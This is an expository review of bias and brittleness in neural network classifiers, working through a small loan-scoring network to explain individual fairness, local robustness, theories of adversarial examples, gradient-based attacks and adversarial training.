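# Bias and Brittleness in Neural Network Decisions, and the Case for Debugging and Repair

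## How two nearly identical inputs can get different decisions

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, not from rules written by a programmer. Banks use classifiers to screen loan applications, employers use them to rank candidates, and hospitals use them to read scans. These programs sometimes give very different answers to inputs that are almost the same. Researchers call this failure bias when the inputs differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race, gender or age that should not affect the decision. They call it brittleness when the inputs differ in a small detail that should not matter, such as one pixel of a photograph or the wording of a sentence. Researchers study these failures in two fields, algorithmic fairness and adversarial robustness. Both raise the practical question of whether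 the people who run such models should look for these failures, try to prove them absent, and correct the model when they find them.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its repair method with a network small enough to work through by hand. This section uses the same network to illustrate all the basic definitions.

### What a classifier computes

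The network takes two numbers and returns one. The first, x1, runs from 0 to 8 and is the protected attribute. The second, x2, runs from −1 to 1 and is an ordinary feature. Ma and colleagues leave both abstract, but it helps to imagine a loan application in which x1 is an age band and x2 records how far last month's spending ran above or below its usual level. The network computes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 6·x2)

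h2 = ReLU(x1 − 6·x2)

score = 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The intermediate values h1 and h2 are the network's neurons, and the multipliers (1, 6, −0.1) are its weights. A large network repeats this kind of calculation many times, with each layer multiplying the previous layer's outputs by weights, adding a constant and applying a function such as ReLU. The weights are set by training, not chosen by a person. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, example by example, towards values that reproduce the labels in a set of past cases.

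The output is a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. Here the classifier accepts applications that score 0 or more and rejects the rest. An applicant at (4, 0) produces h1 = 4 and h2 = 4, which gives a score of 0.2, so the classifier accepts the application. An applicant at (6, 0) scores −0.2 and is rejected. Classifiers with more than two classes compute one score per class and pick the highest.

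The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes. While both neurons are positive, the two x2 terms cancel and the score is 1 − 0.2·x1, which crosses zero at x1 = 5. Once x2 is large enough in either direction to push one neuron to zero, the score becomes 1 − 0.1·(x1 + 6·|x2|). The boundary therefore runs along x1 = 5 through the middle of the x2 range, bends where |x2| reaches five sixths, and slants inwards to x1 = 4 at x2 = 1 and x2 = −1. The bends come from ReLU, without which the network would reduce to one weighted sum and the boundary would be a single straight line.

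Some inputs must lie close to this boundary, and the same is true for any classifier that takes real-valued inputs and does not give them all the same answer. Suppose we start with an accepted input and a rejected input, say (4, 0) and (6, 0), and test the point halfway between them. Whatever the decision there, one half of the segment still has an accepted input at one end and a rejected input at the other. We can keep that half and repeat the test. After ten rounds the two inputs are about 0.002 apart and still get opposite decisions, and the process can continue indefinitely. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a similar proof and illustrates it with a classifier trained on five examples of a single feature. The classifier gets all five right, but its boundary is at about 0.6946, only 0.0054 from a training example at 0.7. For features that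 come in steps, such as a count or a category, the smallest possible change is one step, and there is always some point where one step changes the decision.

### Local robustness, and when a flip is harmless

No useful classifier can keep its answer fixed under every small change to every input, so the standard definition of robustness covers one input at a time. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, with tolerance ε, if every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x. Distance is often the largest change in any single feature, but other measures are also used, such as the number of features that change. An input within the tolerance that gets a different class from x is a counterexample. It is also an adversarial example if someone found it by deliberate search and the model gets it wrong. Local robustness matters in practice because, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified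 Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) points out, real inputs contain sensor noise and uncleaned data.

The example network fails this test at (4.5, 0). That applicant scores 0.1 and gets the loan. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises h1 to 10.5 and drops h2 to zero, so the score falls to −0.05 and the loan is denied. At (4, 0), no change to x2 within its range alters the decision, because the score falls to zero at the ends of the range but never below it. Checking the other values of x1 shows that the brittle applicants are those with x1 above 4 and no higher than 5. Regardless of spending, everyone below that range gets the loan and everyone above it is denied.

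A change of 1 in x2 is not obviously small, since it is half the feature's range. Ma and colleagues stipulate it as the tolerance, and any claim of brittleness depends on a stipulation of this kind. Closer pairs also get different decisions. At x1 = 4.5, the decision flips between x2 = 0.91 and x2 = 0.92, where the scores are 0.004 and −0.002. But a pair that close looks more like an unavoidable borderline case than a defect, because a lender has to set a cutoff somewhere.

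One way to separate tolerable label changes from failures is by confidence. Many classifiers convert their scores into numbers that resemble probabilities, and the highest counts as the model's confidence in its answer. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider a photograph that a model labels "dog" with 95% confidence. Altering a few pixels changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. They regard this as tolerable if the operator discards any answer below 80%, because nobody would act on "cat". If the model instead labeled the altered photograph "cat" with at least 80% confidence, the operator would accept a wrong answer, which is a failure. Their definition of global robustness therefore requires nearby inputs to get the same class only when the model is confident about both.

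Under the usual conversion formula, the example network's confidence never exceeds 73%, so an 80% rule would exempt all of its flips. That exemption would be reasonable if a loan officer reviewed every application, but not if low-confidence rejections were sent out like any others.

Another test is whether the right answer also changed. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) compares the model with a reference judge, such as a human viewing the same images, and leaves out pairs on which the judge also switches. For example, a small change to an image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may switch the judge's answer too, in which case the model is not at fault for switching. This test works well for images but badly for loans, where there is often no judge whose answers everyone accepts.

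Izza and Marques-Silva argue from their proof that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, since a fragile point always exists somewhere. That seems to go too far, because a proof that the decision is stable around one input remains true even if the model is fragile elsewhere. Their argument does show that testing a sample of inputs and finding the model robust around each one doesn't establish that the model is robust overall.

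### Treating similar people similarly

Fairness researchers arrived at a closely related definition from a different direction. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment. They assume a distance d(x, y) that records how different two people are for the purpose at hand. A classifier M is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

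D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two outcomes are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It usually comes with a constant, so that outputs may differ by at most K times the distance between inputs, and Dwork and colleagues absorb the constant into the scale of d.

Their classifiers are randomised. M(x) gives the probability of each decision for person x, and for a yes-or-no decision D can be the difference between two people's chances of a yes. A hard threshold makes that chance jump from 1 to 0 at the boundary. Applicants at x1 = 4.99 and x1 = 5.01 would then satisfy the condition only if d placed them at distance 1, the largest distance the condition can require. A lottery that accepts with probability 1 − x1/10 has no such jump, and it gives these two applicants chances of 0.501 and 0.499.

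The lottery also shows how much individual fairness depends on the choice of d. The lottery is fair under a distance that counts one unit of x1 as 0.1, but x1 is the protected attribute and should not count at all. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) prove that every model, however prejudiced, is individually fair under some distance, because the distance between two people can be defined as the difference between the model's outputs for them. So the condition does not constrain a model until someone chooses d independently of it. Dwork and colleagues imagined a regulator or a civil rights organisation choosing d, and people still dispute who should.

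Setting the distance to zero whenever two people differ only in a protected attribute avoids most of the difficulty. The condition then requires their outcomes to be identical. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) turned this requirement into an automated check. For example, the check runs the model on a loan application, changes only the applicant's race, and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the two inputs form a discriminatory pair. The check doesn't require knowing who deserved the loan, because it only compares the model's two decisions.

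The example network gives opposite answers to the applicants at (4, 0) and (6, 0), who differ only in age band. Whatever the value of x2, an applicant with x1 = 0 gets a yes and one with x1 = 8 gets a no. Every possible applicant therefore belongs to some discriminatory pair, including those whose decision would be the same at any level of spending.

A model can pass the test and still track the protected attribute through other features. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of home address, which may be highly correlated with race. Changing the race on the form doesn't change the address. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains a stricter definition, counterfactual fairness, which compares the decision with the one the same person would have received if the attribute had been different. That comparison includes anything else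 about the person that would also have changed. It therefore requires a causal account of how race shapes addresses, which is much harder to obtain than an edited form.

### Groups and individuals

Most public argument about biased algorithms concerns group disparities, which are differences in outcomes or error rates between groups of people. The size of a disparity depends on which rate is measured. *Machine learning fairness notions* gives an example of twelve job applicants, in which a model hires everyone who scores 0.5 or more. It hires four of the seven men (57%) and two of the five women (40%). Among applicants who deserved the job, it hires 60% of the men and 33% of the women. Among those who did not, it hires half of each group.

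The table also contains a discriminatory pair. A man and a woman are both 26 and married, with the same education and experience, but he scores 0.5 and she scores 0.1. Group figures don't always reveal such pairs. Suppose the example network scores four applicants, two from each of two age bands.

| Age band (x1) | Spending (x2) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 | accept |
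| 4.2 | 1.0 | −0.02 | reject |
| 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.04 | accept |
| 4.8 | 0.9 | −0.02 | reject |

Each band has an acceptance rate of one half, so the groups are equal on this measure. Yet the two applicants with x2 = 0.9 differ only in age, and one gets the loan while the other does not. The older band reaches the same rate only because one of its members had steadier spending. Galhotra and colleagues describe a cruder way to produce the same effect, in which a lender approves the 30% of one racial group with the most savings and a random 30% of the other, so the approval rates match.

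Conversely, a network with no discriminatory pairs can still accept two groups at different rates. Suppose the lender gives the example network x1 = 4.5 for everyone, whatever their real age. The decision then depends only on x2, so no discriminatory pair can exist. The network accepts anyone whose spending deviates by less than about 0.917. If 30% of one group and 10% of another exceed that limit, the acceptance rates are 70% and 90%.

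Dwork and colleagues give a starker example, scaled here to a population of 1,000. The minority has 100 members, 90 of whom have low credit scores. The majority has 900 members, and 90 of them also have low scores. A lender who offers good terms only to people with high scores treats everyone with similar credit alike, but makes the offer to 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority.

They also prove how large such a gap can get. Suppose people in one group are shifted until it has the same spread of characteristics as the other, keeping the average distance moved as small as possible. Under a common choice of D, and with distances no greater than 1, that average equals the largest disparity that individual fairness permits. In the example, 80% of the minority would have to move from low scores to high. If the two classes are a distance of 1 apart, the permitted disparity is 0.8, the difference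 between 90% and 10%. When two groups have much the same characteristics, the average distance is close to zero, so individual fairness ensures near-equal rates. When they differ widely, individual fairness and equal rates can conflict. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that strict parity between groups often means treating similar individuals differently according to their group.

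Group statistics that show no disparity are therefore weak evidence that a model has no discriminatory pairs of individuals, and a model with no such pairs may still produce much worse results for one group. Individual bias, rather than group bias, has much in common with brittleness.

### One specification for both failures

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Put side by side, as Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, set them out, the definitions of individual fairness and local robustness have the same shape:

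for every pair of inputs that count as alike, the decision is the same.

For bias, two inputs count as alike if they agree on everything except the protected attribute. For brittleness, they count as alike if they lie within the tolerance of each other. The pair (4, 0) and (6, 0), with scores of 0.2 and −0.2, breaks the specification under one definition. The pair (4.5, 0) and (4.5, 1), with scores of 0.1 and −0.05, breaks it under the other. Both cases involve the same arithmetic and the same boundary, and nothing in the weights distinguishes an age band from a spending figure. The cases differ only in which change somebody has ruled irrelevant, based on law, ethics or common sense.

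Ma and colleagues define a single neighbourhood around each applicant, in which the protected attribute may take any value and each ordinary feature may change by up to its tolerance. For the applicant at (4, 0), with a tolerance of 1, the neighbourhood covers the network's whole input range, including (8, 1), which scores −0.6.

*fAux* (2022), a paper on fairness testing, writes the robustness and fairness criteria in nearly identical form, but notes that robustness tests look for weakness against anomalous inputs, while fairness tests look for sensitivity to protected attributes. Fairness tests also let a protected attribute change by any amount, from 0 to 8 in the example, so the inputs in a discriminatory pair need not be close together in the ordinary sense. A useful model can still meet the fairness criterion for every applicant by giving x1, the protected attribute, no weight. No useful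 model can keep every applicant's decision unchanged under small changes to the ordinary features, for the reason that Izza and Marques-Silva prove. The same limit applies to the combined neighbourhoods. If every applicant had to get the same decision as everyone in their neighbourhood, the whole population would get one decision, because a series of permitted steps connects any two people. A guarantee of this kind therefore has to specify which inputs it covers.

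Testing means running the model on chosen inputs in search of a pair that violates the specification. One such pair proves that the model breaks the specification, but *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) stresses that a long search that finds none does not show that the model is fair. Verification checks every input in a region at once, often by computing bounds on the output, and ends in a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

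Debugging means tracing a known failure to its source in the training data, the layers or particular neurons. In the example network, the bias arises because x1 feeds both neurons, and both lower the score. Repair means changing the trained model to remove the known failures while preserving its other behaviour. Much of the difficulty lies in preserving that other behaviour. Zhang and Sun point out that a network with all its weights set to zero is perfectly fair, since it gives everyone the same answer. But that network is useless, so a repair must also be judged by its drawdown, the correct behaviour it destroys elsewhere.

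## What theory says about why small changes flip decisions

How much correct behaviour a repair destroys should depend on what caused the failure. If a stray kink in the decision boundary flips a decision, an engineer may be able to remove it without changing other decisions, but removing a pattern the model uses to get most of its answers right will also make some of those answers wrong. Theorists have proposed several causes, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that they still have not agreed on one.

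### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear classifier, which compares a single weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Suppose an adversary may change every input by at most ε. The most effective way to raise the score is to add ε to each input with a positive weight and subtract ε from each input with a negative one. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

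ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|).

If the average absolute weight is m, the shift across n inputs is ε·m·n, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though the limit on each input's change, ε, stays the same.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, with three colour values per pixel. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights are equally large, they typically move the score by about 0.017, which is 55 times less. A model can therefore cope well with sensor noise and still fail when someone deliberately searches for a change that fools it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection,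 but that adversarial training, which adds newly generated adversarial examples to the training data, helped considerably.

Deep networks are not linear, but a ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined together. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the pieces were large enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each input value increases the model's error, then changes every value by ε in that direction. It fooled deep networks reliably, which they took as evidence that the networks are linear enough to be vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces. The network also switches between pieces more often along the attack direction than along a random one. So it is wrong to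 treat a deep network as a single linear function, although small changes can still add up across several pieces.

The Lipschitz constant from the previous section extends the argument to nonlinear models. If a score has constant L, changing each input value by at most ε changes the score by at most L·ε. An input whose score is a distance M from the threshold therefore keeps its decision as long as ε is below M/L. For the linear classifier above, L is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 30.7.

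For a deep network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. In the loan network of the previous section, a change of ε in both inputs moves each neuron by at most 7ε, because the weights are 1 and 6 and ReLU never enlarges a difference. The output layer multiplies this by 0.1 + 0.1, so the limit is 1.4. The true constant is 0.7, because the x2 terms cancel when both neurons are active. The product can grow very quickly with depth and can greatly overstate the danger.

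Estimates from trained networks suggest that this danger occurs in practice. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched for the steepest change in a network's output near each test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. This steepness averaged 426 for an ordinary network and between 13 and 28 for networks trained with the most effective robustness methods.

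*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step produces adversarial examples in untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews such theorems and reports that the change needed is roughly the length of the input divided by the square root of the number of input values. For 3,072 values, that is about 2% of the input's length, ignoring logarithmic factors. So flawed training data cannot fully explain the vulnerability, though these theorems leave open whether training could remove it.

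### When no classifier can avoid them

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that for some kinds of data every classifier is vulnerable. Their simplest case places all inputs on the surface of a sphere. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, about 10% of the northern hemisphere lies within 0.1 of the equator. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of it does, and fewer than one point in a million lies further away. A classical geometric result, the isoperimetric inequality, implies that no other boundary does better. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half the sphere, then a random member of that class is either misclassified already or within ε of a wrong answer, with probability at least

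1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread.

Images fit better in a cube, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. For ordinary straight-line distance the corresponding bound is

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is again the peak density of the class. For a class that fills half the cube evenly, U is 2, and with ε = 1 the bound is 99.94%. In an image with 3,072 inputs, a distance of 1 amounts to changing each value by less than 5/255. No repair could make a classifier robust on such data. It could only move the failures around.

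Real images are far more concentrated than this. Their neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas almost every point in the cube looks like television static. If a class fills one ten-thousandth of the cube, U is 10,000 and the bound at ε = 1 falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is also weak when the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel, as it does in most experiments.

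Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging images of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not make the best possible classifier more fragile relative to the size of the image, but ordinary networks became easier to fool. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also reports experiments in which dimension contributes to vulnerability. These experimental results are compatible with the proof if extra inputs make robust classifiers harder, but not impossible, to find by training. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable than those trained on enlarged digits with about the same number of inputs, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to CIFAR-10's more varied images. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data,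 the distance measure and the strength of the adversary.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) draws a more hopeful conclusion from a toy problem, classifying points on two concentric spheres. In this problem, even a small error rate on ordinary inputs puts adversarial examples close to typical inputs, so reducing that error would also make the classifier more robust.

### Accuracy against robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a problem on which the most accurate classifier is necessarily fragile. Each case belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature that matches its class 95% of the time, plus many weak features that each lean slightly towards the right class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 standard deviations towards the right class. A single weak feature identifies the class 51% of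 the time, but their average identifies it 99.9% of the time. An adversary who moves every weak feature by 0.06 standard deviations towards the wrong class makes that average wrong 99.9% of the time.

Any classifier that is 99% accurate on these data is at most 19% accurate under this attack. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases. A classifier that errs in only 1% of all cases must get at least four fifths of those right, so it has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The adversary can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases, and the classifier then gets at most a fifth of them right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Robustness here lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, however much training data there is.

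The proof requires an attack large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Yang and colleagues checked whether the usual attacks on images are that large. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while an attack is usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031. In all four image collections they measured, the gap was at least three times the limit, after they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images. They prove that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. The measurements come from samples, so they do not prove that every possible dog image is far from every possible cat image, but they make an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness unlikely for these images. Loan applications are probably different, because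 one applicant may repay and another default even when their records are nearly identical.

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with a problem whose size depends on the number of training examples. For a million examples, each case has 26 large features, each +1 or −1, and a table with 67 million entries assigns an arbitrary class to each combination. A 27th feature is tiny, but its sign always gives the class. A classifier can easily learn to use that feature, and it will be perfectly accurate until an adversary erases the feature. A robust classifier must instead reproduce the table, and a million examples cover less than 2% of it. On average over all such tables, any learning method achieves less than 51% accuracy under attack.

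CIFAR-10 is somewhat like this. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which its images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of the test images correctly from what remained. A robust classifier cannot use signals that faint, because a small change erases them. Prach and Lampert also found that robustness rose steadily with more training data, so at least part of the trade-off seen in practice seems to come from a shortage of data.

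### Bugs or features

The best-known dispute in the field is about signals like these. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers fail under small changes because they rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not a person could see it.

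To test this, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and picked a target class, say cat. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. With random targets, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Traces of visible features that leaked into the altered images could have produced some of that accuracy. A second version made this explanation much less plausible by giving each class a fixed target, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A classifier that relied on the visible content would then get the ordinary photographs wrong, but the new classifier still got 43.7% right. The alterations must have contained something that helps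 to recognise real cats.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern may be useful for one kind of training and worthless for others. They built image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained on them with labels and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same method achieved on natural images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 0.791 of their usefulness and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with more classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts, which is a fair objection to treating them as real properties of dogs and cats. The objection matters less for repair, because most deployed classifiers learn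 from labels, and removing a shortcut that produces right answers still lowers their accuracy.

Some adversarial examples seem to be simply bugs. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) identify these by training four more copies of a model from different random starting points. An alteration that also changes the copies' answers probably uses a feature of the data, while one that barely affects them exploits a quirk of the attacked model and counts as a bug. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and changes of at most 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks counted as bugs under the loosest cut-off and 23.1% under the strictest. When changes of up to 8/255 were allowed, the figure under the loosest cut-off was 0.2%.

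Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment with alterations designed not to affect the copies. The resulting classifiers learned nothing useful, scoring 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. The bugs were also fragile. Slight random cropping, rotation and recolouring returned about 86% of these images to their original label, compared with under 5% of images from a standard attack. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp line between bugs and features, and any percentage depends on the cut-off. Still, bugs make up much of what the very smallest changes exploit, while features account for nearly everything at the sizes researchers usually test.

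### Concepts that share neurons

One recent explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if they are represented as three arrows 120 degrees apart. Fully activating one concept then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, so the interference stays small. But an adversary can nudge many unrelated concepts together, and the small effects add up as they do across pixels in the linear argument. If 100 concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.5.

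Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks that had to pass evidence about 6, 30 or 90 classes through 2, 10 or 30 neurons. They used the weights to calculate the most damaging change to the input, then compared it with the changes that an automated search found. The calculated and found changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. Attacks made for one network worked on another 5% of the time when the two arranged their concepts differently and 98% of the time when the arrangements converged. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

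Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition, the sharing of neurons among concepts, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 concepts and 20 neurons, more sharing generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. In a full-sized image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced sharing, and only with an indirect measure, so the case for real networks is weaker. Their account would also explain the relabelling experiment, since the alterations would contain mixtures of useful concepts.

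### How a deleted trait comes back

Pooling many weak signals also explains how a model can respond to a protected attribute it never receives. Tsipras and colleagues do not discuss fairness, but their arithmetic applies if we replace the class with membership of one of two groups. Suppose a lender deletes race from its data and keeps 100 other inputs, such as postcode, shopping habits and length of employment. Each differs between the groups by 0.4 standard deviations on average, so a single input identifies an applicant's group only 58% of the time. If the inputs vary independently within each group, their average identifies it 98% of the time. Deleting half the inputs lowers this only to 92%. Real inputs are correlated, which weakens the effect, but with a correlation of 0.1 between every two inputs, the average of all 100 is still right about 73% of the time.

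Training on past decisions can reward a model for reconstructing race, though it doesn't force the model to do so. If loan officers rejected one group more often, the model will match their decisions better by inferring group membership from other inputs. No single input needs a large weight. With a weight of 0.05 on each of the 100 inputs, the two groups' average scores differ by 2, although each input contributes only 0.02 to that difference. Group membership then affects the score much as an adversary does, by moving many inputs slightly in the directions that change the score.

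### What each explanation implies for repair

If failures are bugs, repair should take little effort, and Crawford and colleagues found some support for this using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights where small changes barely affect the error. It cut the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% under the loosest cut-off. Earlier experiments had found that the method gave some robustness to small attacks without reducing ordinary accuracy. But it left the average change needed to manipulate the model's features at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

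Features are harder to repair, because the model has to stop using patterns that make it more accurate. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, this lowers accuracy from 99% to 95%. More data might reduce the drop on real images, if Prach and Lampert are right that robust patterns exist but take more examples to learn. In a linear model, halving all the weights makes no decision safer, because it halves both the shift that an adversary can cause and every score's distance from the threshold. The model has to rely on different inputs instead. If superposition is the cause, Gorton and Lewis expect repair to use up capacity, since a network that keeps its concepts separate can represent fewer of them.

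A proxy for a protected attribute can also be a useful predictor. An address that reveals race may help to predict repayment, and a model that stops using it loses both kinds of information. The measured drop in accuracy can be misleading, though, because lenders usually measure accuracy against past records. If those records contain prejudiced decisions, some of the drop occurs only because the model agrees with them less often, and a lender with no other records cannot tell how much.

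## Experiments that change an input slightly

The theories of brittleness leave open how severe trained models' failures are in practice and how hard they are to find. To study both questions, experimenters take an input that a model gets right, change it in a way that should not matter, and check whether the decision changes. Some use a search program to find the most damaging change within a set limit. Others shift a photograph by a few pixels, add fog to it, or reword a question, without looking for the worst case.

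### How a search finds an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started this line of work in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that image classifiers gave wrong answers after tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image that people could hardly see. Other networks with a different design or different training data often misclassified the same altered images.

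The standard search today is projected gradient descent, which repeats the single step of the fast gradient sign method many times on a smaller scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual recipe. The program starts from a random change δ within the limit ε. At each step it moves every input value a small distance α in the direction that increases the model's error, then trims any change that has grown beyond ε:

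δ ← trim(δ + α · sign(gradient of the error))

In the experiments on CIFAR-10 images, each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. The search takes ten steps of up to 2/255 each to produce training examples, and 40 steps in most of the tests.

This kind of search can miss a failure. In the loan network from the first section, the applicant at (4.5, 0) has a score of 0.1, and setting x2 to 1 would lower it to −0.05. Suppose the search may change only x2 and starts from the applicant's own value, 0. Both neurons are active there, so their x2 terms cancel, the gradient is exactly zero, and the search never moves. If x2 instead starts above 0.75 or below −0.75, one neuron is inactive and the gradient leads to the failure. One random start in four falls in those ranges, so at least one of ten random starts succeeds about 94% of the time.

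Several early defences produced the same illusion in larger networks. They left the failures in place but made the gradients flat, noisy or unavailable, so a simple search found nothing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. The paper's improved searches defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

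Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches that needs no tuning. It finds failures that a long gradient search misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A ResNet-101 kept 46.5% accuracy under a 100-step gradient search and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The most robust of the four kept 63.9% and 62.3%. Any such score is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because a better search might find more failures.

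### Adversarial training and its cost

The defence that has best survived stronger searches is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* error small:

minimise over weights: the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of error(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image and y is its correct label. The program solves the inner problem approximately with a gradient search, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image it found. The next search runs on a slightly different network and has to find new weaknesses. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step version takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training.

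*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Images | Change allowed per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
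|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training helps a great deal, since attacks of this size make an ordinary model misclassify almost all the images it otherwise gets right. But even on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the robust model still misclassifies about a fifth of such images under attack, and on CIFAR-100 it misclassifies two fifths. Progress also seems to have slowed, since the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024 when Bunzel compiled these figures in July 2026.

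The accuracy gap between the last two columns overstates how much robustness reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average gap fell from 17.9 points to 8.5 across all 30 robust ImageNet models, and from 12.0 points to 7.6 on CIFAR-10. About 60% of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but this problem did not affect the ImageNet comparisons. A company that adopted a robust model would accept several more mistakes per hundred ordinary images in exchange for protection against attacks that might never happen.

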